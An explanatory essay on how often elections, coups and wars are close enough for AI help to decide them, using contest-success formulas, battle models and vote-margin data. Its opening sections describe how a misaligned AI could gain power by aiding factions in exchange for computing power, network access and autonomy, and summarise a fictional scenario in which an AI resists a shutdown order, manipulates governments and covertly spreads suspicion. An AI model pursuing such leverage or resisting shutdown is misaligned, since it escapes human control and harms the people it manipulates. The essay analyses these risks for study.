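# Which human contests are close enough for AI help to decide them

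## What does it mean for AI help to decide a contest?

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems, and no longer people, have the power to decide how the world goes. Researchers who study this worry mainly about misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Some discussions picture a single, extremely capable system that defeats all of humanity. A weaker system might have its own aims but no realistic chance of seizing power alone. It poses a different problem because people are already fighting one another, and some of them want help.

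A contest is any struggle in which one side's win is the other's loss, such as an election, a coup, a war or a fight for a company, and a faction is any human side in a contest. Suppose two factions of roughly equal strength are fighting for control of a country. A misaligned AI that couldn't beat either faction by itself approaches the leader of one. It can read intercepted messages, plan supply routes and write propaganda faster than the leader's staff. In return it asks for computing power, access to the faction's networks and permission to act without a person approving each step. If the leader accepts and wins, the new government relies partly on the AI that helped install it. If the leader refuses, the AI can offer its help to the other side.

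This scenario interests people who study AI takeover because a weaker AI could bring it about. An AI would have to outweigh everyone combined to overpower humanity, but it needs to outweigh only the gap between two sides to tip a contest. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers AIs of this weaker kind, which arrive too early to have a good shot at taking over. It proposes that people pay such an AI to help make later AIs safe. A faction in a civil war would instead want help winning the war.

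*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) imagines a population of brilliant chimpanzees who will produce vaccines or political strategies if people get their incentives right, but who have no intrinsic wish to be helpful. If the chimpanzees could help somebody win a senate race or achieve military dominance, some people would use them despite the risk, and those who held back would lose. *Tales of Takeover in CCF World*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay about gradual takeovers, cites European colonisation as a precedent. Native leaders often invited Europeans in even though they understood the threat to their independence. A leader who was losing a civil war would offer the British a foothold in exchange for military aid, the other side would make a deal with the French to keep up, and after enough rounds one European power or another owned the whole country. Similarly, the United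 States and China might each give AIs a few key jobs to gain an edge, and put off asking whether the AIs are trustworthy.

Other writers have looked at what happens after the win. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, suggested that people imagine "humans vs. humans-with-AI-advisers" instead of humans against robots, with the advisers somehow ending the war as the real rulers. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is mainly about people who seize a state using AI far more capable than the system in the scenario above. It also allows for plotters who unwittingly rely on a misaligned AI that hides its aims. Their coup might well succeed until the AI took power for itself. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters make the AI's own bid for power very easy, because they have to trust it to seize power and cannot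 easily use other people to keep it in check.

Leaders may not be so rash. Forethought expects fewer people to attempt a coup with an AI whose misalignment is obvious, so the remaining risk comes from AIs that conceal their aims and from factions too desperate to care. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that civil wars and other smaller wars produce that desperation. A government under attack has little time for safety testing, and in a state worn down by a long war, AI may take over intelligence and administrative work that people used to do. But they call this the most speculative of their three hypotheses and put no numbers on it. They also see a case for the opposite effect, since a leader who cannot risk a failure in the field may prefer slower systems that behave predictably. All of this rests on argument and analogy, because nobody has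 yet documented a misaligned AI bargaining its way into a human war.

### Useful, decisive, pivotal

Help is *useful* if it raises a side's win probability (its chance of winning, judged before anyone knows the outcome) or lowers its costs, even slightly. Help is *decisive* if the other side would have won without it. An AI is *pivotal* if its choice of side determines who wins.

An election shows the differences most easily because the votes are counted. Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by 50,250 votes to 49,750. The *margin*, the final gap between winner and loser, is 500 votes. Suppose also that we know an AI working for A brought out 300 supporters who would otherwise have stayed at home. Without them A would still have won by 200. The help was useful, since nobody knew before the vote that A could win without it, but it did not decide the election. If the final count were the same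 but the AI had brought out 600 supporters, A would have lost by 100 without them, so the help would have been decisive.

Whether the AI was pivotal is a separate question, because it depends on what would have happened if the AI had worked for B, not if it had stayed out. The table assumes the AI could have brought out as many voters for B as it did for A, and adds a third case in which it moves only 100 voters.

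| Voters the AI can bring out | AI works for A (what happened) | AI stays out | AI works for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A wins by 500 | A wins by 400 | A wins by 300 |
| 300 | A wins by 500 | A wins by 200 | B wins by 100 |
| 600 | A wins by 500 | B wins by 100 | B wins by 700 |

When the AI could sway 300 voters, it was pivotal even though the help it gave A was not decisive. A would have won without the AI's help but lost if the AI had helped B. A therefore had a reason to pay for the AI's help, even though A didn't need it to win, because this would keep the AI from helping B.

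If the AI had persuaded 300 of B's voters to switch to A, the gap would have moved by 600, because each switch takes a vote from B and gives one to A. The help would then have been decisive with half as many people as it would have needed by turning out new voters for A. Reports that a campaign "moved" some number of votes therefore mean little unless we know whether those people switched sides or were new voters.

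Whether AI decides a contest also depends on the rival's own AI. Suppose A's system brought out 600 voters, B's brought out 250, and A won by 500. Without A's system, A would have lost by 100. Without either system, A would have won by 150. So A's help was decisive given that B had help too, but AI overall did not change the winner. The second comparison depends on the *net advantage*, the gain from one's own AI minus the rival's gain from its AI, which here is 350 votes. The colonial case is similar. Once the British backed one side and the French the other, much of the military aid may have cancelled out, and both European powers kept their footholds.

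### Close beforehand and close afterwards

A little help can change the winner only if the contest is close, meaning that a small change would reverse the result. In ordinary speech, "close" can mean either that the odds were near even beforehand or that the final margin was small. These often go together, but either can occur without the other, so a small margin doesn't prove that the odds were near even.

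Even odds describe what people know before a contest, and the result may still be lopsided. Polls may put two candidates level a week before the vote but be off by several points in the same direction in every district, so that one candidate wins everywhere by four points. When two armies of equal size meet, one may collapse in a week because a single defeat breaks its morale. Observers would be right to call these contests toss-ups but wrong to expect close results. Conversely, an incumbent given a 95% chance of winning can end up in a recount. Studies of turnout face the same problem. Most have measured how close an election was by its final result, which voters could not know when deciding whether to vote. More careful studies use opinion polls, earlier results or, in two-round elections, the gap in the first round.

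The distinction matters here because leverage depends on how close a contest looks beforehand, while decisiveness depends on how close it actually is. Leverage is the ability to extract concessions, such as resources, access or autonomy, in return for giving or withholding help. A faction makes its concessions before the outcome is known, so they depend on how its leaders see the odds at the time. For example, a candidate facing level polls might give an AI full access to the campaign's accounts and data, then win by ten points. The AI's help did not decide the result, but the AI still has the access. A second candidate might feel safe, turn the AI away and lose by 40 votes on a recount. The AI gained nothing from this candidate, even though its help might well have been decisive.

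The leaders' own estimate is what counts, but it can be wrong, and an AI that wants their business has a motive to make them feel vulnerable. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a fictional scenario its author developed with the team behind the *AI 2027* forecast, is built around such an AI. The United States has ordered the developer of Agent-4, a misaligned system, to shut it down. Agent-4 writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, telling them that the United States intends to dominate the world and will be able to within a year. It offers to put them on an equal footing for now, and promises that they can watch everything it does and shut it down. Meanwhile, tens of thousands of disguised online accounts spread suspicion of Washington. More than a dozen governments begin to use Agent-4, at first for low-stakes tasks, and as tension rises, many nations let it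 run the targeting for drones and missiles.

The offer goes to these countries because the United States and China have strong models of their own and so lose less by refusing. Even at the height of the crisis, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally put their chance of taking over at only 10%, and most of that depends on turning people against each other. The story is fiction, and its author chose how the governments would react, but it is still a useful illustration because Agent-4 gains access to weapons systems before it has won a war for anybody. How much an AI can demand in return for help that is useful but not decisive is a matter of bargaining and needs separate treatment.

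### Why "the AI decided it" is hard to prove

Saying that AI decided an election means comparing the actual result with the result there would have been without the AI. The example above specifies how many voters the AI brought out, but in a real election somebody has to estimate that number. A very good estimate might run from 200 to 1,000 in an electorate of 100,000. That range is narrow by the standards of social science, but it includes the margin of 500, so the study would have measured the AI's effect quite well without showing whether it was decisive.

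Even if every effect were known exactly, it could still be unclear which cause decided the contest. Say A won by 500 votes, and the AI was worth 600 votes to A, a newspaper's endorsement 550, and dry weather in A's suburbs 700. Without any one of them, B would have won, so three people could each truthfully say that a different cause decided the election. The narrower the margin, the more causes are decisive. If A had won by only five votes, a late bus could have been one of them. Causes can also be decisive only in combination. If the AI was worth 300 votes and the endorsement 250, neither was decisive alone, but removing both would have made A lose by 50.

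AI help can decide a contest while having only a small effect. If an election is close enough, a system that moves a few dozen votes can decide it, but so can the weather or the bus service. Whether the AI decided the election therefore depends as much on how close the result was as on what the system can do. For judging whether AI help is a route to power, a better measure is how often help of that size would have changed the winner across many contests of the same kind.

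It is harder still to tell what decided a war or conquest, because there are no votes to count and each one happens only once. The conquest of Mexico, which Kokotajlo uses as a model for small forces with large effects, is an example. Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men. By the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. Smallpox had swept through the land between those dates. Quite possibly the Spanish decided the war for the allies who wanted to be rid of Aztec rule, and the allies also decided it for the Spanish, for the same reason that the endorsement and the weather both decided the election.

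To separate the causes, Kokotajlo asks what would have happened if Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home. He doubts that they would have taken Mexico, and concludes that the Spaniards' strategy and diplomacy mattered as well as their weapons. The test is reasonable, but the answer is a judgment, and his changed. When readers objected that he had neglected disease, he limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, then removed the limit after reading three long histories. He says that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. There is less room to dispute that, after the victory, the Spanish broke their treaties and subjugated the allies who had fought beside them.

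### Five settings, two questions

Single cases settle little, so it makes sense to look at whole classes of contest. The classes that cover most of what people have in mind when they discuss the scenario are elections, coups, civil wars, wars between great powers, and corporate battles such as a fight for control of a company. For each class, we need to know how often contests are close, judged beforehand or afterwards, and how far help can move them. Where nobody has measured the effect of AI help, we can use the effect of comparable help, such as a foreign patron's.

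Judging whether AI help could decide a contest requires knowing both how much the help shifts the result and how close such contests usually are. Help that shifts an election by one percentage point will rarely change the winner if most winners lead by twenty points, but it will change many winners if most lead by two. How much an edge of a given size improves the odds of winning is a further question, and the mathematics differs from one kind of contest to another.

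The evidence differs just as much between contests. There are thousands of elections, and each produces a vote count from which a margin can be calculated. Forethought points out that a coup may succeed with a few battalions if they can keep other forces from intervening, but it is far from obvious whether to measure its margin in battalions, in hours, or by one colonel's decision to stay in barracks. Great-power wars are so rare that any frequency estimated from them rests on a handful of cases.

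## How much does a small advantage change the odds of winning?

An AI that makes an army or a campaign 10% stronger does not make it 10% more likely to win. The same help might add twenty points to the win probability or almost nothing, depending on how strong the two sides were to begin with and how much luck the contest involves. Economists who study lobbying, lawsuits and wars describe this relationship with a *contest success function*, a formula that turns the sides' strengths into their chances of winning. The best-known version comes from Gordon Tullock, who used it in 1980 to study lobbying:

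p = a^m / (a^m + b^m)

Here p is side A's win probability, and a and b are the strengths of sides A and B, measured in any shared unit, such as soldiers, dollars or hours of work. The exponent m is the *decisiveness* of the contest, meaning how much strength, rather than chance, determines the winner. This is separate from whether a particular piece of help was decisive. If m is 1, a side with 60% of the total strength wins 60% of the time, like someone holding 60% of the tickets in a raffle. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, call contests with a low m "noisy". As m falls towards zero, each side's chance of winning approaches 50%, whatever their strengths. As m rises without limit, the stronger side's chance approaches 100%, however small its lead.

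A's odds, its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing, are (a/b)^m. A 10% gain in A's strength therefore always multiplies its odds by 1.1^m, which is 1.1 if m is 1, 1.21 if m is 2 and about 2.6 if m is 10. How much this raises A's chance of winning depends on its starting odds. The table gives A's win probability before and after a 10% gain.

| A's strength before the help | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 10 |
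|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to B's | 50.0% → 52.4% | 50.0% → 54.8% | 50.0% → 72.2% |
| 10% below B's | 47.4% → 49.7% | 44.8% → 49.5% | 25.9% → 47.5% |
| Half of B's | 33.3% → 35.5% | 20.0% → 23.2% | 0.1% → 0.3% |
| A third of B's | 25.0% → 26.8% | 10.0% → 11.9% | 0.002% → 0.004% |

When m is 1, A's starting strength hardly changes the value of the help, which adds 2.4 percentage points to A's chance of winning if the sides are even and 1.8 points if A has a third of its rival's strength. When m is 10, the help adds 22 points if the sides are even and practically nothing if A is far behind. How close the sides are therefore matters most in contests where luck plays little part. Even if we know that a coup is such a contest, for example, we can't tell how much a small advantage would help until we also know how evenly matched the sides are.

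We can also work out from these gains how often the help would be decisive. If it raises A's chances from 50% to 55%, A wins about five more contests in every hundred, and these are the ones the help decides, assuming it never makes A lose a contest it would have won. The AI's choice of side decides about twice as many, because the AI could have helped B instead. When the two sides are evenly matched and m is 2, A wins 55% of the time with the AI's help and 45% of the time when the AI helps B, so the AI's choice decides about one contest in ten. When m is 10, it decides 44 in a hundred.

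Nobody has a good estimate of m for most of the contests that matter here, but sport is an exception. *Application of the Pythagorean Expected Wins Percentage and Cross-Validation Methods* (Boudreaux, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) fitted the formula to 390 seasons played by Major League Baseball teams between 2003 and 2015, with runs scored as a and runs allowed as b, and estimated m at 1.86. A team that scores 10% more runs than it allows should therefore win about 54% of its games, or 88 in a season of 162. The formula typically missed a team's actual total by about four wins, and a less common formula did slightly better. But runs already reflect much of the luck in the games, so measuring strength by players' pay would probably have given a lower m. Similarly, m may be different for soldiers than for money, so an estimate is of little use without the unit in which strength was measured.

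### Ratios and differences

In Tullock's formula only the ratio of strengths counts, so 110 soldiers have the same chance against 100 as 110,000 have against 100,000. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative in which the difference counts:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(b − a)))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and k, like m, sets how strongly an advantage affects the odds. With k at 0.04, ten extra soldiers raise a side's chances from 50% to 60%, whether the armies number a hundred or a hundred thousand.

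Hirshleifer preferred the difference form in many cases for two reasons. First, in the ratio form, a side that commits nothing loses everything as soon as its opponent commits anything, yet some nations surrender without a fight and keep part of what they had. The difference form leaves such a side a small chance or share. Second, he thought extra troops are worth most when the armies are level, which is where the difference curve is steepest. The ratio curve is steepest a little below parity. With m at 2, one more soldier helps most when a side has about 58% of its rival's strength and a 25% chance of winning. This matters because AI help could come as a percentage gain, such as better aim for every gunner, or as a fixed addition, such as a thousand drones. In the ratio form, a percentage gain is worth most to a side at parity, while a fixed addition may be worth more to a side somewhat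 behind.

Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest Success Functions*, showed that both forms follow from a few axioms. More effort must raise a side's own chance of winning and lower its rivals' chances, and two sides that swap efforts must also swap chances. The most important axiom is independence from irrelevant alternatives, which says that a third party's effort does not affect the outcome between the other two. If we also require that multiplying everyone's effort by the same number leaves their chances unchanged, we get the ratio form. If we instead require that adding the same amount to everyone's effort leaves their chances unchanged, we get the difference form. The independence axiom places no restriction on two-sided contests, and it is doubtful when there are more sides, because a third candidate may take most of her votes from one of the other two. Jia and colleagues note that some studies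 of real contests contradict the axiom.

The available data don't show which form is better. *Contest Success Functions* (Hwang, 2009) found no consensus and fitted both forms to battles from seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) reports that the ratio form suited the seventeenth-century battles. The two forms give such similar predictions that telling them apart would take an unrealistic amount of data. The choice matters a lot for a side that is far behind, but it makes little difference for a small advantage between well-matched sides, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short stretch.

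A contest can also be even when one side is stronger. An army defending prepared ground usually has an advantage, so economists give the defender's term in the formula extra weight. If the weight is 2, an attacker of equal strength wins only a third of the time. If m is also 2, the attacker needs about 41% more strength for even odds. A small advantage may therefore help an attacker more when it already looks much stronger.

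### The same calculation for an election

In an election, the natural measure is the margin, and forecast error represents luck. Suppose a forecast of the margin has a standard error of three points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the result will be within three points of the forecast about two-thirds of the time. Suppose also that an AI working for candidate A moves the margin half a point toward her, or 500 votes in an electorate of 100,000.

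The help raises A's win probability from 50% to 56.6% if the forecast is a tie, from 15.9% to 20.2% if she trails by three points, and from 2.3% to 3.3% if she trails by six. That is over six times as many percentage points in a tied race as when she trails by six.

The gain of 6.6 percentage points in the level race is the probability that A would have lost by less than half a point without the help. If the standard error were one point instead of three, half a point would add 19 percentage points to A's chances in a level race, but only about half a percentage point if she trailed by three points. A smaller standard error has a similar effect to a high m because it leaves less to chance.

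The forecaster's error comes partly from real uncertainty about what voters will do by polling day and partly from ignorance of opinions they have already formed. An AI with better information than the public polls could remove part of that ignorance, and would then know which races were close enough for it to swing. If it could choose among many races, it would change the winner more often than these averages imply. Vote counts would show how many real elections are that close.

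### Lanchester's square law

Some models of battle leave out luck altogether. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published the best-known one in 1916, a year after M. Osipov had worked out much the same equations in a Russian military journal. In Lanchester's model of aimed fire, each army loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the number of enemies who are still shooting:

dx/dt = −ry and dy/dt = −sx

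Armies X and Y have x and y soldiers. Each Y soldier puts X soldiers out of action at a rate r, and each X soldier puts Y soldiers out of action at a rate s. These rates measure the soldiers' effectiveness. The two equations imply that sx² − ry² stays the same throughout the battle. An army's fighting strength is therefore the effectiveness of each soldier multiplied by the square of the army's numbers, which is why people call this the square law.

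If two armies of 1,000 fight and X's soldiers are 10% more effective, then s is 1.1, r is 1, and the quantity starts at 1,100,000 − 1,000,000 = 100,000. When the last Y soldier falls, 1.1x² must still equal 100,000, so x is about 300, and nearly a third of X's soldiers are left. The advantage compounds because every Y soldier who falls stops shooting, so X loses fewer soldiers from then on and can do more damage. A 10% advantage in numbers helps even more. An army of 1,100 would finish with about 460 soldiers against 1,000 equally effective enemies.

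In this model the stronger side always wins. Hirshleifer observed that it is the limit of Tullock's formula as m goes to infinity. If it described war well, a small advantage from AI would always decide a battle between well-matched armies.

But the result depends on strong assumptions. Every soldier must be able to find and hit any enemy, and everybody must keep firing. Effectiveness must stay constant, so soldiers can't tire and the ground can't change. Nobody may arrive, hide, retreat or surrender. Lanchester had another law for fire aimed at an area instead of at individuals, in which each side's losses depend on the size of both armies. Under that law, the more effective army in the example still always wins, but with only about 90 soldiers left.

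Stymfal (2022), in a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, traces the square law's use as the default model for large modern battles to a 1954 study by Engel, who verified it with data from Iwo Jima. Stymfal accepts that the law may work in some cases, particularly where forces are concentrated. Iwo Jima came close to the model's conditions because it was a small island from which the defenders could not retreat.

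Lanchester's square law has done badly elsewhere. Researchers have daily records of troops and losses for Kursk, the 1943 tank battle between Germany and the Soviet Union, and for the German offensive in the Ardennes in the winter of 1944–45. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) found that none of the basic laws fitted either battle particularly well, or did consistently better than the others. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (Fricker, 1998) concluded that neither of Lanchester's two laws fitted the Ardennes. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) lists nine tests on data the institute had compiled, eight of them done by outsiders without its knowledge, and none could establish the square law.

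*Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) examines Kursk in more detail. It cites an earlier study in which the square law accounted for 29% of the daily variation in losses and the area-fire law for 62%. When the earlier researchers split the battle into four phases, such as attack on prepared defences and withdrawal, every law accounted for about 80%. A model that used only the average losses in each phase did as well, so the equations added nothing to knowing what kind of fighting was going on. Pincombe and colleagues also found that for most of the battle, the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired each day was unrelated to how many German soldiers were in action, which undermines the idea that more soldiers mean more fire.

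Numerical superiority also seems to matter much less in broader data on battles than Lanchester's equations imply. Jia and Skaperdas describe a study by Rotte and Schmidt of battles since 1600, in which raising the attacker's numerical superiority from about two to one to about three to one added only about five percentage points to the attacker's chances of winning. Good leadership added 45 points and good intelligence 26, though the leadership figure is probably too high because the historians who rated the generals already knew who had won. An AI could plausibly supply good intelligence.

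### When both sides have help

So far only A has had AI help. If B has it too, the odds depend on the net advantage. In the ratio form, equal percentage gains cancel. If AI makes both sides 10% stronger, a/b doesn't change, and neither do the odds, whatever m is. If A gains 20% and B gains 10%, A is only about 9% stronger relative to B. If the two were equally strong before AI and m is 2, A then wins 54% of the time, compared with 59% if B had no AI.

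Whether "the same help" cancels depends on what form it takes. Suppose A has a strength of 100 and B has 300, and each receives an AI worth 100. In the ratio form with m at 2, A's chances double from 10% to 20%, because the AI doubles A's strength but adds only a third to B's. Equal percentage increases would cancel. In the difference form, equal amounts cancel, and equal percentages favour the stronger side because they widen the gap. For example, an AI that makes intelligence analysts faster most helps a government that already employs thousands of them, while an AI that replaces analysts most helps a rebel group that has none. So even if every faction could use the same system, the weaker factions might gain or lose from it.

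When AI helps both sides equally, the gains cancel, but each side may still find the help hard to give up. If two sides are evenly matched with m at 2, and one drops its 10% gain while its rival keeps one, its chance of winning falls from 50% to 45%. Both may therefore keep using AI even though it gives neither an advantage, much as rival native leaders kept granting footholds to the British and the French. The gains cancel only while both sides have them. A faction whose AI is six months ahead has an advantage for six months, which is more than enough time for a coup.

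### Why people fight close contests

If small advantages matter mainly in close contests, their effect depends on which contests people choose to fight. Many possible contests never take place because one side expects to lose. A politician who is 30 points behind in private polls does not run, a company with a hopeless case settles out of court, and officers who find too many regiments loyal to the government give up the idea of a coup. The contests that do take place should therefore be closer, on average, than all the contests that could have happened.

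Hirshleifer's difference form produces this kind of surrender. In one of his examples, a prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, and k is 0.04. The first side spends about 66, and the second does best by spending nothing and accepting a 7% chance of winning. Ewerhart and Sun, in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, extended the analysis to any number of rivals who value the prize differently. They found that at most one rival makes any effort unless there is very little noise. Gennaioli and Voth (2014), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, see something similar in European history. As wars came to depend on money after 1500, internally united states built up their power to tax, while in the paper's model divided states rationally dropped out of the competition.

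The sides that stay in also adjust to one another. A party moves money to districts where the polls have tightened. Pincombe and colleagues consider a suggestion that commanders assign troops according to the threat they expect, which could explain why the numbers of German and Soviet soldiers in action at Kursk tended to rise and fall together. In a model by the economist Eric Rasmusen, a leader tries harder than a follower, but both try hardest when they are level. Jia and Skaperdas warn that these responses make m difficult to measure. A side that is losing may give up and a side that is far ahead may ease off, so the effort that researchers record depends partly on how the contest was going.

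Rivals' adjustments to each other keep contests close, which makes a small advantage from AI help more valuable. But a rival who notices the help can respond with more money or troops and cancel some of it.

AI help could also change which contests begin. Suppose a rebel group will fight only if it has at least a 20% chance of winning. If it has 48% of the government's strength and m is 2, its chance is 19%, so it doesn't fight. If AI help makes it 10% stronger, its chance rises to 22%, and it starts a war that it may well lose.

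This selection argument deserves only limited weight, because people will enter a contest without an even chance if it is worth the effort and risk. A ruler who expects execution if he loses power will fight with a 5% chance of winning, and a minor party may run candidates for the publicity alone. In Tullock's ratio form, the weaker side never drops out. If it did, its rival could cut its effort to almost nothing, and the weaker side would then gain by coming back in.

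Even odds are not in themselves a reason to fight. Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 100, each has a 50% chance of winning, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whatever the outcome. Each can expect 40 from a fight, so both would do better to split the prize evenly. If the odds are 80 to 20, the stronger side can expect 70 and the weaker side 10, so both would do better with an 80 to 20 split. In either case, they should settle if both know the odds and can trust each other to keep a bargain. But suppose the odds are 80 to 20 and the weaker side believes they are even. It then expects 40 from fighting, while the stronger side expects 70. Those add up to 110, and no division of 100 can satisfy both, so they fight even though the contest is lopsided.

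On this view, people fight because they disagree about the odds. Such disagreements are probably more common when the sides are nearly equal, since it is harder to tell who is ahead, but if both sides are overconfident, they may also fight when an outsider would have called it hopeless for one of them. Bluffing can also lead to lopsided fights. A weak faction may threaten to fight in the hope of better terms, and if its rival refuses, it has to back down or enter a contest it expects to lose. A strong faction may instead hide its strength to keep the advantage of surprise. If a faction hid its AI help this way, its rival might enter a contest it would otherwise have conceded.

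## How often are elections decided by a sliver of votes?

Most elections are not close, even though candidates who expect to lose can choose not to run. *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote* (Mulligan and Hunter, 2001) covers 16,577 US House elections between 1898 and 1992 and 40,036 state legislative elections between 1968 and 1989. The median winning margin was 22% of the votes in the House races and 25% in the state races. These figures exclude more than 14,000 races in which one side had no real opponent, and including them would make the typical margin larger.

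Only one of the House races came down to a single vote. In 1910 a Democrat won New York's 36th district by 20,685 votes to 20,684. The five next closest races had margins of 4, 4, 5, 9 and 9 votes, and every other winner was at least 14 votes ahead. State races are much smaller, with a median of about 13,700 votes compared with 106,000 for House races, and more of them were this close. Of 40,036 state races, seven were decided by one vote and two were tied, or about one in 4,400. Such results are even more common in smaller districts. In November 2026 four people won seats by one vote each in the New Hampshire House of Representatives, which has 400 members for a state of about 1.4 million people, according to Political Wire's *Recounts Find Four Who Won by a Single Vote* (2026).

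An AI working for a campaign would hope to move more than one vote, so the share of races that finish within a point or two is more useful here than the share decided by a single vote. Mulligan and Hunter found that margins below ten points are spread roughly evenly, so a House race is about as likely to finish within one point as between five and six. Half of the races finished within 22 points, which suggests that a little over 2% of contested House races finish within one point, about 5% within two and 11% or 12% within five. The shares for state legislatures are similar. The House data stop in 1992, and parties have since redrawn many districts to make them safer, so the shares may be lower now.

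If an AI moves the margin one point towards a candidate, it changes the winner only when she would otherwise have lost by less than a point, which happens in about one race in 90. An AI that could have helped either candidate by that much could have decided about one race in 45. Because margins are spread evenly, twice as much help doubles both figures.

Those odds are for a race picked at random. In a race that forecasters rate as even, with the three-point standard error from the earlier example, the same one-point shift raises a candidate's chances by about 13 percentage points, more than ten times as much.

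### Why large electorates do not produce small margins

The median gap between the candidates in the House races was 18,021 votes. If 106,000 voters each tossed a fair coin, the typical gap would be around 300. Voters do not choose independently, because they live through the same economy, hear the same scandals and mostly keep to the same party, so their choices lean the same way. Mulligan and Hunter found that very close elections are rarer than a model of independent voters predicts.

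Bigger electorates usually have bigger gaps in votes between the winner and the runner-up. Ten thousand more votes for the runner-up would change the winner in a fair number of state legislative races and some House races, but hardly ever in a national vote in a large country. The exception is a country where the result depends on separate totals for states or districts.

### The US Electoral College

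Americans choose their president through 538 electors, and nearly every state gives all its electors to whoever wins the state. A candidate who carries Florida by one vote gets as many electors as one who carries it by a million. As a result, 537 votes in Florida decided the presidency in 2000, as did 3,773 in California in 1916 and 889 in South Carolina in 1876.

*The Risk of Narrow, Disputable Results in the U.S. Electoral College* (Geruso and Spears, 2020) uses several existing models of presidential elections to test whether those elections were flukes. Geruso and Spears had built one of the models with a colleague from the votes of 1836 to 2016. Two others, by Nate Silver and by Andrew Gelman and colleagues, were forecasts of the 2020 election that used polls. Each model assigns a probability to every possible combination of state results. For each combination, one can calculate the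 smallest number of ballots, in a state whose electors settle the result, that separates the winner from defeat. Adding up the probabilities of all the combinations where this margin is below a given number of ballots gives the chance of an election at least that close.

The estimated chance that 7,500 ballots or fewer in a single state decide the presidency was better than 1 in 40. For 150 ballots it was a little under 1 in 1,000, and for 75,000 it was about 1 in 6, or about 1 in 4 if two or three states are counted together. Models that go back to 1836 also gave a high chance of close results, even though the parties were different and far fewer people could vote. Geruso and Spears conclude that results like those of 2000, 2016 and 2020 are to be expected. In 2020, ballots equal to 0.028% of the national turnout, spread over three states, would have changed the winner.

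A national popular vote would almost never be decided by 75,000 ballots or fewer. About 150 million people vote, so 75,000 ballots are 0.05% of the total. If national margins were spread evenly between zero and ten points, one election in 200 would be that close, compared with one in six under the Electoral College. In a state with five million voters, 75,000 ballots are a margin of 1.5 points, which is ordinary for a competitive state.

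A national popular vote would probably produce fewer close results than the Electoral College, even if parties campaigned differently and brought it closer. Geruso and Spears compared the Electoral College with presidential elections in other countries and with US elections for governor and senator, where parties already compete for a plain majority. The Electoral College was ten to a hundred times more likely to produce a close result than any comparable popular vote. They also calculated that for a national popular vote to be close as often, results would have to cluster so tightly around a tie that the probability of any candidate ever winning more than 50.5% would be below one in ten billion. Candidates have often exceeded that share, so this second check is hard to dispute.

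A system of states does not always have this effect. Suppose a country has three states of equal size, and one candidate wins two of them by ten points each and loses the third by twenty. The national vote is a tie, but changing the winner would require moving a state by ten points. Geruso and Spears show with a simple model that the effect depends on how each party's voters are spread across the states. In the United States, they happen to be spread so that the deciding state is often close.

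The Electoral College is attractive to anyone offering help because a few tens of thousands of votes in the right states may be enough to decide a presidential election. Pollsters usually know several months ahead which half-dozen states could be decisive, but not which of them will be. The campaigns know this too, and already focus most of their money and attention on those states.

### Peru, Colombia and Brazil in 2026

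Popular votes for president sometimes end in near ties. On 7 June 2026 Keiko Fujimori beat Roberto Sánchez in the second round of Peru's election by 9,223,396 votes to 9,173,755. The gap was 49,641 votes, or 0.27 points, according to the official count in WTOP News' *Proclaman oficialmente a Keiko Fujimori como presidenta electa de Perú* (2026). The turnout figure in Crónica Viva's *Elecciones 2026* (2026) implies that nearly 1.3 million people, 26 times the margin, went to the polls and cast no valid vote for either candidate.

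In Peru's 2026 presidential election, many factors were each enough to change the result. Sánchez won more votes than Fujimori inside Peru but lost because of the votes of Peruvians living abroad, according to Libertad Digital's *Keiko Fujimori, proclamada presidenta electa de Perú* (2026). Two days after polling, with 96% of ballots counted, he was ahead by fewer than 20,000 votes. He later alleged fraud, without evidence according to Libertad Digital, and asked the electoral tribunal to annul the overseas vote, which would have made him president. The tribunal refused.

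Peru's 2026 presidential runoff was its third in a row with a gap of less than 50,000 votes. Fujimori had lost by about 42,000 in 2016 and 44,000 in 2021. If one runoff in fifty were that close, three in a row would happen about one time in 125,000, so something about Peru must make its runoffs close. The reason may be that a crowded first round sends two candidates to the runoff whom most voters did not want. In April 2026 Fujimori and Sánchez beat 33 others, but neither reached 20% of the vote, according to ABC News' *Peru's presidential runoff shows a razor-thin gap between candidates* (2026). An average over all countries hides places like Peru, where the previous two results already suggested that a small edge might matter.

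Colombia's runoff two weeks later was close by ordinary standards, but its margin was several times as wide. Abelardo de la Espriella beat Iván Cepeda by 251,854 votes out of 26,095,504, or 0.97 points, according to the official result in Minuto30's *CNE lo hace oficial* (2026). The total includes 427,026 blank votes, which Colombia counts as valid. Corrections to the count were never likely to change the outcome. Between the first tally and the final one, de la Espriella gained 624 votes and Cepeda lost 400, and Cepeda's campaign withdrew its objections.

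Uno TV's *Colombia entra al top de las 10 elecciones presidenciales más cerradas* (2026) lists the ten closest presidential elections of the past 25 years, as compiled by Luis Carlos Ugalde, a former head of Mexico's electoral institute. All ten finished within one point, and three were in Peru. The list is rough. It uses a partial count for Peru's 2026 election, which the official gap would move from second place to fifth. It also omits Honduras's 2025 election, which Nasry Asfura won by less than a point and which would push Colombia out of the ten.

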